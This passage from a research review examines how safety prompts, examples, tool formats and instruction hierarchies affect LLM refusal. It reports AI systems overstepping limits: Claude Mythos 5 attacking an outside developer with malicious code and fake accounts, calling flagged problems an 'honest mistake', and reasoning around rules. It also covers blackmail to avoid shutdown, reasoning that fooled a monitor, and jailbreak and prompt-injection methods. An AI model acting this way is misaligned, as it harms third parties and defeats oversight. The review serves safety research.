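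Examples and safety prompts can also interfere with each other. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two safety prompts that both tell the model to refuse harmful requests. The role prompt begins "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant", and the task prompt begins "Your task is to provide helpful, accurate, and safe responses". The researchers then added either three harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, or three refusals. The table gives the share of safe answers to 520 harmful requests, each in six jailbreak disguises.

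| Model | No prompt | Role prompt | Role + harmless examples | Role + refusals | Task prompt | Task + harmless examples | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 84.3% | 94.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 97.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.5% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
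| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 52.0% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

Without examples, both prompts made every model safer, and the reasoning model gained the most. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. Their averages don't support so clear a contrast, because the gain of about 2 points for role prompts leaves out the reasoning model, while the loss for task prompts includes it. Across all five models, harmless examples raised the role prompt's results by an average of 0.1 points, and examples of refusals lowered them by 0.9. For the task prompt, harmless examples lowered results by 6.6 points and refusals by 8.7. Across four sets of requests, adding examples lowered the average result for all four combinations of prompt and example type, by between 0.6 and 4.0 points, but the results varied widely.

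The losses are a problem for the idea that examples are just evidence for a concept. On that view, three refusals should make refusal more likely, but they made four of the five models less safe under the task prompt. Qwen 7B also lost 21 points with the harmless examples, though a question about Paris should make no difference.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples draw attention away from the instruction. This is plausible, since Guardieiro and colleagues improved obedience by boosting attention to an instruction. But the two prompts are similar in length and appear in the same place, so the examples should weaken both equally. The study also used only one wording of each, so the difference may come more from those particular sentences than from roles and tasks.

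### Instructions that have nothing to do with harm

Neutral instructions also reduce refusal in models of several types and sizes, even though they introduce no rival character. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* also reports an attempt to restore refusal by steering one small model, Qwen3 1.7B.

If the instructions merely lowered the activations' score along the refusal direction, adding that direction should reverse the effect. A vector made from prompts without neutral instructions did not reverse it, but vectors related to instructions rather than refusal did. The neutral text therefore seems to have changed how the model represents refusal in that context, or how later layers respond to it. The idea that one concept simply outweighs another describes this poorly.

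A second case shows in more detail what such an instruction displaces. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. They put each question to two models of about 8 billion parameters, with and without the answer options. Both models sometimes refused the open questions but almost never the multiple-choice ones. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they usually refused in open form as on the others.

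Llama 3.1 nearly always starts its refusals with "I". On questions it usually refused in open form, the probability of starting that way was about 0.5 when the prompt listed the options but didn't demand a letter. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05, so the options themselves weren't the main cause of the drop in refusals. The instruction worked equally well in the system message and in the user's message, and in three different wordings.

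Epifantsev and colleagues then traced how Llama's answer formed across its layers. For open questions, the tendency to refuse built up gradually from around layer 11. For multiple-choice questions, the model selected a letter between layers 15 and 18, and the tendency to refuse never formed. Activations for open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to the refusal direction. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, the similarity was about 0.035, hardly more than the 0.03 for harmless text.

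To test whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal, they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of beginning a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Choosing a letter and refusing do seem to compete in Llama, but these heads account for only a small part of that competition, since refusal stayed rare. In Qwen3, disabling the corresponding heads didn't restore refusal at all.

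The fall in similarity to the refusal direction is better evidence than the low probability of "I", because it concerns the state of the network before it writes anything. The low probability of "I" could simply reflect obedience to a format that leaves no room to refuse. Still, a system with the goal of preventing harm would have reason to break the format, since a correct letter still conveys the answer. The first view needs adjusting as well. "Answer with a letter" and "refuse" conflict because only one of them can determine the next token, not because their meanings are opposite.

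The form of a request can affect whether a model refuses it, even when the meaning stays the same. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compares a statement, the matching question, and the question followed by an affirmative answer, which asserts the same thing as the statement. The researchers selected 13 cases in which a model refused the statement but neither of the other versions. In 12 of them, restoring the difference in activations that remained between the statement and the affirmed question brought the refusal back. Thirteen hand-picked cases can't show how common this is, but they do show that refusal can depend on something in the activations besides what the text asserts.

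### Strings without meaning

Jailbreaks made of gibberish are the hardest for a theory based on meaning to explain. A search algorithm with access to a model's weights can find a string of word fragments that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to it. No reader would take such a string as a reason to comply. It is also hard to imagine pre-training documents in which such strings introduce a careless assistant, so the model is very unlikely to have learned to treat them as evidence of one.

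Marks and colleagues accept this, but reply that such a string corrupts the model's portrayal of the Assistant. Researchers typically choose the string because it makes a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here's", more likely. Once the answer has started this way, the ordinary inference about character applies, because a speaker who has just agreed to help will probably go on to help. Marks and colleagues compare the attack to changing a character's behaviour by getting the story's author drunk.

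They also explain what would count against their view. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know any better, or may be using the digits to send readers a coded message. Only the coded message would count against the view, because it would show that the text has a purpose other than portraying the character. On this reasoning, a nonsense string shows an author's limits but is not evidence against the view.

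The reply is reasonable, but it leaves the theory as hard to refute as before and doesn't predict which inputs will displace the Assistant. The claim about the opening words is easier to test. Researchers could insert the same compliant opening without the string and see whether the model continues just as readily. If it does, the string is needed only to produce the opening, as the reply implies. If the model keeps complying only while the string is present, the string corrupts more than the opening.

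One result does suggest a quirk of the network rather than persuasion. Anil and colleagues attached an optimised string to each example in their attack. Without any examples, the string made harmful answers drastically more likely, but it had a much smaller effect in longer contexts. They suspect that the string's effect depends on its position in the text. That would fit a quirk, since a persuasive idea should still work when moved to another paragraph.

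The first view usually combines two claims, and gibberish jailbreaks support only one of them. The first claim is that a prompt works by making concepts more or less active. Arditi and colleagues' experiment supports this, since a gibberish string lowered the activations' similarity to the refusal direction. The second claim is that the model activates a concept because the text is evidence for it, and this fails for gibberish. The result doesn't count for or against the goal view, because the string could stop the model from refusing without changing its goal.

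### Naming what is forbidden

Safety prompts consist largely of prohibitions, and a prohibition has to mention what it forbids. People who try not to think of a white bear often think of one. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes a similar problem in language models, where mentioning a topic in the prompt makes a model more likely to bring it up, even when the mention is an instruction to avoid it.

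Whether a prohibition makes its subject "more active" depends on what the prohibition is compared with. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's activations. It was easiest to recover after a plain mention, somewhat harder after an instruction to suppress it, and far harder when the text didn't mention it. The strong version of the white bear effect, in which suppression makes a concept more active than a plain mention does, didn't appear consistently, though a few attention heads and middle layers occasionally showed it.

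The timing and the surrounding text also seem to matter. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that the forbidden concept rebounded immediately after an instruction such as "do not mention X". The rebound grew with longer distracting text, or text related in meaning, while repetition helped the model suppress the concept. Early layers suppressed the forbidden word, and a few attention heads in the middle layers amplified it. The rebound lasted longer in models that distinguished more sharply between neutral and negative mentions, which is surprising if the rebound comes from overlooking the word "not".

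The words a model produces matter more to a developer than the state of its activations. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines cases in which a model used a word after being told not to, and compares the word's probability with and without the instruction.

| Effect of the instruction on the forbidden word's probability | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Lowered it by more than 0.1, but not by enough | 39.9% |
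| Lowered it by 0.1 or less, or left it unchanged | 32.9% |
| Raised it | about 27% |

In most failures, then, the prohibition made the model less likely to use the forbidden word or had little effect. The late layers often promoted the word more strongly than the instruction suppressed it, which is a clear case of one influence outweighing another. In about a quarter of the failures, naming the word made the model more likely to use it. This was the typical kind of failure when the model was already unlikely to use the word. The paper suggests naming a category instead, as in "Do not mention any cities" rather than "Do not say Paris", but leaves testing this to later work.

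These experiments concern words and topics, and refusing a request is a different task. A user who asks for something dangerous has already named it, so a prohibition that names it again adds little risk. A general rule such as "Never give harmful information" names no specific subject. The risk is greater when a prompt names many forbidden subjects, most of which the user would never have raised. For instance, a shop's assistant that must not discuss a rival's products might do better with an instruction to discuss only the shop's own.

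### Whose instruction wins

Most of the competing text discussed so far did not openly contradict the developer's instructions, but users often ask for the opposite of what the system prompt demands. Developers try to settle such conflicts in advance with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system message above the user's message, and the user's message above text from tools and retrieved documents. Under OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, for example, models were supposed to follow the developer when the developer and the user disagreed.

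Ackerman and Panickssery describe how the roles differ in the training that teaches a model this ranking. System messages in the training conversations contain no bad requests, and the good answers always follow them. Assistant messages are usually the model's own text and stay within the rules. User and tool messages come from elsewhere and may contain errors, insults or harmful requests. The markers around each message therefore become clues about how to treat its text.

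In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models from 2024 had learned the ranking. They wrote 100 ordinary tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and added pairs of rules that no answer could satisfy together. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences and the user message fewer than five. They put each rule in the system message in turn, and a program could check which rule the answer followed. In one version, they also stressed in the system message that the model must always follow the rule given there.

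| Model | Follows a rule given alone | Follows the system's rule in a conflict, average | The same, with the rule stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 9.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 29.9% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 45.8% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 40.8% | 63.8% |

The first and last columns cover short prompts, while the averages also include longer ones. These models are old, so the figures shouldn't be read as current rates. The conflicts concerned style, and a model might follow a rule about weapons more reliably than one about capital letters. Still, all six models could follow the rules, so their failures in the conflicts reflect the ranking and not a lack of skill.

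Larger models didn't reliably do better. Models remarked on the contradiction in at most 20.3 per cent of answers, and doing so didn't reliably help, since Llama 8B still followed the user's rule in half of the cases where it did. All six models also preferred lowercase to capitals, and answers with more sentences to those with fewer, whoever had asked for them.

Geng and colleagues then dropped the system message and put both rules in the user's message, with labels that implied different authority. They attributed the rules to a chief executive and an intern, to a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or to 90 per cent of experts and a minority. Among answers that followed exactly one rule, the table gives the share that followed the one with more authority.

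| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

The researchers conclude that social hierarchies learned in pre-training influence models more than the system and user roles do. This fits the first view, because familiar ideas about experts and bosses would then outweigh the ranking of roles added in post-training.

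However, a model that ignored the labels would score 50 per cent, because each rule carried the higher authority half of the time. Against that baseline, the chief executive label barely affected Qwen's choices, and Claude followed the intern more often than the chief executive. Only the appeal to a majority clearly influenced all three models. Qwen also showed a strong preference for the user, following the user's rule in more than four out of five clear cases, so the low scores in the first column do not indicate a missing hierarchy. The position of the user's rule may have favoured it, because it came later and next to the task. In the social test, by contrast, the rules shared one message and the researchers varied their order.

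It is hard to tell from these results alone how much training on the hierarchy helped. OpenAI had explicitly trained its models on it, and they did better than the other four. When GPT-4o pointed out a contradiction, it followed the user's rule less than 1 per cent of the time, although it often followed neither rule. But the companies' models differ in many other ways, so a fair test would compare one model before and after the training.

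Ackerman and Panickssery made such a comparison for a related skill, recognising that a supposed record of the assistant's own behaviour really comes from the user. Half of their training attacks used genuine role markers and half used invented ones, which an attacker must use when the software strips real markers from the user's text. Even without retraining, invented markers stopped the longest attacks from working on three of the four test sets, so Llama evidently relied on the real markers to identify the speaker. Retraining made it more resistant still.

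Markers aren't a model's only clue to who is speaking, though. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". Their attack kept its slope and seemed, if anything, to become more effective. Over many examples, the model's internal representations of the substitute labels came to resemble those of the real ones, apparently because the pattern of the conversation showed which speaker was which. An attacker who can't use the official marker can therefore sometimes use examples to teach the model a new one.

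The same difficulty affects text that isn't meant to address the model. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or document, hoping a model will obey it. The hierarchy ranks such text lowest, but the model first has to recognise it as material to work on. Hwang, Kim and colleagues show in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* that this is difficult even without an attacker. If a user asks for a translation of a note that reads "Summarise the minutes in one line", a model may start summarising. Models made such mistakes even when explicitly told in the prompt to keep the task separate from the text.

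This mistake is natural if any text that looks like an instruction makes the model more likely to follow it. But a model that has the goal of obeying its developer could also make it, by being wrong about who is speaking. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the model, in the same context, who wrote the sentence and whether the sentence has any authority. If the model answers correctly and still obeys the sentence, it hasn't misidentified the speaker.

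## Safety instructions in long agent tasks and deployed products

An agent can stop following a safety rule, such as "Never expose private data", even though nobody has contradicted it. The text that accumulates during a long task may outweigh the rule, or the software may drop the rule when it shortens the context. The rule may also remain in the context while the agent finds reasons why it doesn't apply. A developer who sees only the exposed data can't tell which of these happened. The difference matters because repeating the rule helps an agent that has lost it but may do little for one that has decided it doesn't apply.

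### Drift away from a prompted goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied agents whose instructions gave them one goal while their environment encouraged them to pursue another. They define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. They measure it by comparing the agent's choices with a neutral baseline, so the agent's ability to repeat its goal doesn't affect the result. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure, but some drifted far more than others. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

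Some of the tests first had the agent pursue a different goal as a means to its main one. For example, an agent that has to cut a company's emissions might first need to earn the money to do so. After a hundred profitable trades, it may just go on trading. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents become more prone to copying patterns as the context grows, and by then the context consists largely of their own earlier actions. Those actions work rather like the examples in many-shot jailbreaking, except that the agent wrote them itself. This fits the first view, and it suggests that the later text outweighed the goal even though the agents still had the instruction.

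*Inherited Goal Drift* builds on the code from this study and reports that contextual pressure can still undermine an agent's goal. It also cites Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business in which even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Those failures weren't about safety, but an agent that loses track of its main task is unlikely to keep following the rules it was given.

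A safety rule is harder to enforce when breaking it would help the agent. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models in invented scenarios took harmful actions such as blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. Explicit prohibitions in the prompt made these actions less common but did not eliminate them. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the remaining cases, because the prohibition was still in the prompt. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

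### Tool descriptions and refusal

An agent may be less safe than a chatbot even before it takes its first step. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same harmful requests in a chatbot format and an agent format. The model refused 58 per cent of the requests in the chatbot format and 3 per cent in the agent format, which included a role description, instructions for using tools and tool specifications.

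To find the cause, the researchers took 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each into a harmless one with as few changes as possible. They derived a refusal direction from 70 per cent of the pairs, all in chat format, and scored the requests in the remaining pairs along it in several formats. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

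| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, padded to the length of the agent input | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Chat with role description and tool-use instructions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Full agent input, with tool specifications | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| The same, with specifications as ordinary text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
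| The same, with nonsense words in the specifications | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The tool specifications caused most of the drop, and length alone can't explain it. Agents usually receive these specifications as structured data, with nested brackets and a type field for each argument. Rewriting the same information as ordinary text restored much of the separation. Keeping the structure but replacing the words with nonsense restored very little, so the format matters much more than what the tools do. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use has linked this format with taking action. The instruction to answer with a single letter, described in the previous section, suppressed refusal in a similar way.

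The table somewhat overstates the loss, because a direction derived from chats may fit agents less well. Llama's AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.834 with a direction derived from requests in agent format, which removes about half of the drop. The format still affects behaviour, though. When the researchers subtracted the average change that the format makes to the activations, Llama refused 47.5 per cent of harmful agent requests instead of 5 per cent. Doubling the strength of this correction made 77.5 per cent of the outputs unusable.

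They also tested a safety prompt that describes common kinds of harmful request and tells the agent to refuse them. Their own method, SafeKeep, adds a separate check. The model first reads the tool specifications as ordinary text, and only requests it judges safe go on to the agent. The test contained 176 harmful requests and 176 similar harmless ones. The figures below for harmless requests are calculated from the paper's overall accuracy.

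| Model | Harmful requests refused: no safeguard | Safety prompt | SafeKeep | Harmless requests handled correctly: no safeguard | Safety prompt | SafeKeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 30% | 72% | 99% | 71% | 86% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11% | 46% | 73% | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40% | 48% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39% | 43% | 57% | 94% | 93% | 87% |

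In Llama, the safety prompt stopped about 25 more harmful requests in every hundred and spoiled about 28 more harmless ones, so it seems to have made the agent less willing to act but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen's gain on harmful requests was much larger than its loss on harmless ones. The prompt changed little in the two commercial models, and most harmful requests still went through. SafeKeep did far better, but both commercial models handled fewer harmless requests correctly with it, a drop that the paper's averages partly obscure.

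The safety prompt also did little against instructions planted in tool results. When the planted text told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, attacks on Llama succeeded 37 per cent of the time with the safety prompt and 38 per cent without it. In Qwen, the rate rose from 56 to 67 per cent. The safety prompt was short and always present, but other text outweighed it, including tool specifications that had nothing to do with harm.

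### An attack on a real developer

In July 2026, a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, went beyond its task on the live internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was measuring how well models could break into computer networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute tests such abilities under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that 10 of 122 runs contained a total of 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

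In the most serious run, Mythos 5 had to find a piece of data hidden in a simulated company network. It tried permitted methods, failed, and concluded that the network obtained software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then chose a project whose developer had nothing to do with the test, submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again. The developer never accepted it, and the run ended only when the model used up its token budget. AISI found no real-world harm.

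*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full system prompt for this test. The prompt has no safety rule, and it tells the model not to give up if its first approach fails. According to the model's notes, the task named some networks as out of scope but didn't mention outside developers. The attack therefore didn't break an explicit rule about them, although most human testers would have understood the limit without one.

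In some other tasks from the same tests, a mistake put the network needed for the solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route anyway in 7 of 10 such runs. This was a clearer breach, since the rule was explicit and directly relevant and the model put the task ahead of it. The model may also have reasoned, correctly, that the ban was an error, but a ban offers little protection if an agent overrides it whenever it looks like an error.

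These runs are some of the better evidence that a prompt can give a system a goal. Mythos 5 kept pursuing the hidden data as circumstances changed, trying one method after another despite setbacks. On the second view, a system should treat a safety instruction this way, but in these tests Mythos 5 pursued the task this way and treated the limits on it as obstacles. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three similar incidents partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

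### Correcting the facts and forbidding the attack

AISI then replayed the incident to find out what would have stopped it. In long tasks, the software periodically replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from that, a step called compaction. Järviniemi and colleagues compacted the record just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, then edited the summary. They made up to 16 edits, which made it increasingly clear that the developer was a real person with no link to the test. For example, they added that the developer's account was older than the exercise, that an attack would have consequences for real people, and that the developer was not an authorised target.

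The model started from each edited summary and either continued its task for up to 50 turns or answered direct questions about the developer. A second AI simulated the results of all its tool calls, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to all 16.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 started to answer more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done to the developer. With this section, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

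The command worked where sixteen facts had not, even though one of those facts was that the developer was off limits. This is encouraging for people who write safety prompts, but it is some evidence against the idea that a model has the goal of avoiding harm. A model with that goal should need only the facts, because it could infer from them that it should stop. Mythos 5 evidently did infer this when asked, but then didn't act on it.

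With only 25 runs, the true rate under the command could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. The command came at the end of the summary, where it may have had more influence than a line at the top of a long prompt. The summary still contained a ranked list of next steps for the attack, so the model read its own plan alongside an order to drop it. In one of the three runs, the model considered this contradiction in its reasoning.

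*Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation, a kind of "momentum" in which the model's notes and earlier actions suggest to it that somebody has approved its present course. This resembles the copying of patterns that Arike and colleagues found, but Mythos 5 kept finding new ways to continue the attack, which an agent that only copied its past actions would be unlikely to do.

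### Reasoning around a rule

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by saying that the developer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 arguments for this that they judged clearly invalid. The most common, in 90 per cent of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 34 per cent, the model argued circularly that the exercise had to be solvable, so the route through the developer must be the intended one.

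Another argument, found in 17 per cent of answers, is more troubling for safety prompts. It is roughly that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the developer can't be an outsider. The model used the rule as a premise for breaking it. A prompt such as "This exercise never involves real people" could strengthen this argument instead of preventing the attack. A rule that says what to do when in doubt, such as stop and ask, would be harder to use as a justification for attacking.

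New evidence doesn't seem to have led to these conclusions. As the attack continued, Mythos 5 increasingly described the developer as simulated. Yet Claude Opus 5 assessed the tool results from 25 runs and found evidence against a link between the developer and the exercise in 18, no evidence in 6 and evidence for a link in only one. The invalid arguments also all favoured continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training had rewarded whatever conclusions let it finish its tasks, but this remains a hypothesis because they lacked the details of the training.

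Reasoning around a rule can't explain every attack. Across the models in the replay, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack contained any explicit written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A simpler explanation for the other runs is that the task outweighed a concern the model would have expressed if asked. In those runs, a reminder to consider the effects on outsiders might help, as a similar reminder did with Fu and colleagues' fragmented requests.

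A rule against harming outsiders is of little use when the developer's prompt has led the model to believe that no outsiders can be affected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems. In all four, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet.

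Faulty reasoning also makes violations harder to detect. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a monitoring system at Anthropic would probably have missed one of these incidents, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

### Newer models

AISI wanted to know whether other models would start such an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore built 100 simulated security tasks, each with a named target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and examined its reasoning when it did not try.

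| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
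| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The right-hand column is important for interpreting the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score zero, but GPT-5.5 did so mainly because it predicted that the attack would fail, so a more capable version might attempt it. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. For GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, doubts about whether the situation was real may have encouraged attacks. It stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were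 fabricated, so it may have carried out some of its attacks because it thought it was playing a game.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The gap between 30 and 0.3 per cent presumably reflects different scenarios and a broader definition of harm.

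In one of AISI's two experiments, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 had to start the attack themselves, and they almost never delivered malicious code. In the replay, where the summary recorded an attack already under way, all three frequently continued it, even though they said when asked that it would harm real people. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Opus 5.5 didn't continue the attack. The replay counted preparations as well as completed acts, so the two experiments' rates aren't directly comparable. But the pattern fits Anthropic's idea of momentum, and it means that a rule that keeps an agent from starting an attack may not get it to stop one later.

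### When the context gets shorter

An agent can also lose a rule completely. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, described this happening with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had access to Yue's email. Yue had told it to suggest messages to delete and to do nothing without approval. This worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which removed the instruction from the agent's context, and the agent began deleting messages. The rule failed because it was missing, not because other text outweighed it or the agent reasoned its way around it. Both views explain this failure the same way, since text that is no longer in the context can't supply a concept or a goal.

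Compaction can also keep a rule but change the facts it depends on. In the AISI incident, the original summary called the outside developers "personas" and used other wording that made real people sound simulated. An agent that resumed from this summary could have applied the rule "Don't attack real people" and still attacked the developer. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced this wording with neutral language in all their experiments, so it can't explain why Mythos 5 continued in the replay, but it may well have contributed to the original attack.

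Lost instructions are comparatively easy to restore. Software can keep the developer's rules outside the part of the context that it compacts and reinsert them word for word after every summary. Distorted facts are harder to guard against, because the model writes the summary and the software has no independent record of who is real.

### Rules in a product's system prompt

A few lines in a system prompt can change how a product behaves for millions of people. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

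In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI blamed an update that had added several instructions to the bot's prompt, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, the instruction about tone led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, instead of answering responsibly or refusing.

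In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, an instruction to match the tone of a thread would raise γ, the weight of each example in the context. A few hateful posts could then have the effect of many, even if the prompt contained no request for hatred. The new instructions and the posts together outweighed the model's usual restraint. This explanation comes from the company responsible, but it is plausible, and it means developers have to test a harmless-looking line about style as carefully as a line about safety.

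The same speed makes the system prompt a convenient place to fix problems. In its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the general-release version, Anthropic reports that updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat product, largely dealt with some child safety issues. Anthropic was still working to address them in training for future models. Companies that build their own products on the model write their own system prompts, so such a fix doesn't reach their users.

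## Whether safety trained into the weights holds better

For any single token, a prompt has exactly the same effect as a small change to the weights, so the contrast between safety training and prompting is less sharp than it seems. Developers tend to see training as reliable and prompting as fragile because a fix in the weights reaches every product that uses the model and cannot be lost when the context is summarized.

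### A prompt as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved this by looking at the point where attention passes its result to the multi-layer perceptron. The perceptron first multiplies the incoming activation by a grid of weights, W. Call the activation A without the prompt and A + δ with it, so that δ is the shift the prompt causes. To get the same result without the prompt, someone would have to change the weights by an amount ΔW that satisfies:

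(W + ΔW)A = W(A + δ)

The smallest change that works is:

ΔW = W·δAᵀ/‖A‖²

Here δAᵀ is a grid of every number in δ multiplied by every number in A, and ‖A‖² is the squared length of A. Multiplying δAᵀ by A gives δ times ‖A‖², so dividing by ‖A‖² leaves exactly the shift the prompt would have caused.

Dherin and colleagues checked a fuller version of the result in a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems. The layers' outputs with the real prompt and with the altered weights differed by about a millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the theory to every token position and to later layers. The equation describes a different computation that would have the same result, but the model never actually changes its weights.

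In September 2026, a group mostly from Google applied the idea to safety prompts. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, write the altered weights as W multiplied by:

S = I + δAᵀ/‖A‖²

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every activation unchanged. S, the Safety Operator, turns the activation without the safety prompt into the activation with it.

Suppose A = (1, 0) and δ = (0.2, 0.5). S then has the rows (1.2, 0) and (0.5, 1). Multiplying it by A gives (1.2, 0.5), which is A + δ, as it should be. Multiplying it by δ gives (0.24, 0.6), which is δ stretched by a factor of 1.2. This factor is an eigenvalue of S, and the general formula for it is:

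λ = 1 + (δ·A)/‖A‖²

The paper uses λ to measure how strongly a safety prompt influences the model. In this example, λ includes only the 0.2 of the shift that lies along A, not the 0.5 at right angles to it. If δ were (0, 0.5), λ would be 1, as if the prompt had done nothing. The researchers reply that activations with and without the prompt point in nearly the same direction in practice, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. But the similarity in this example is 0.92, so a similarity above 0.9 still allows a large sideways shift.

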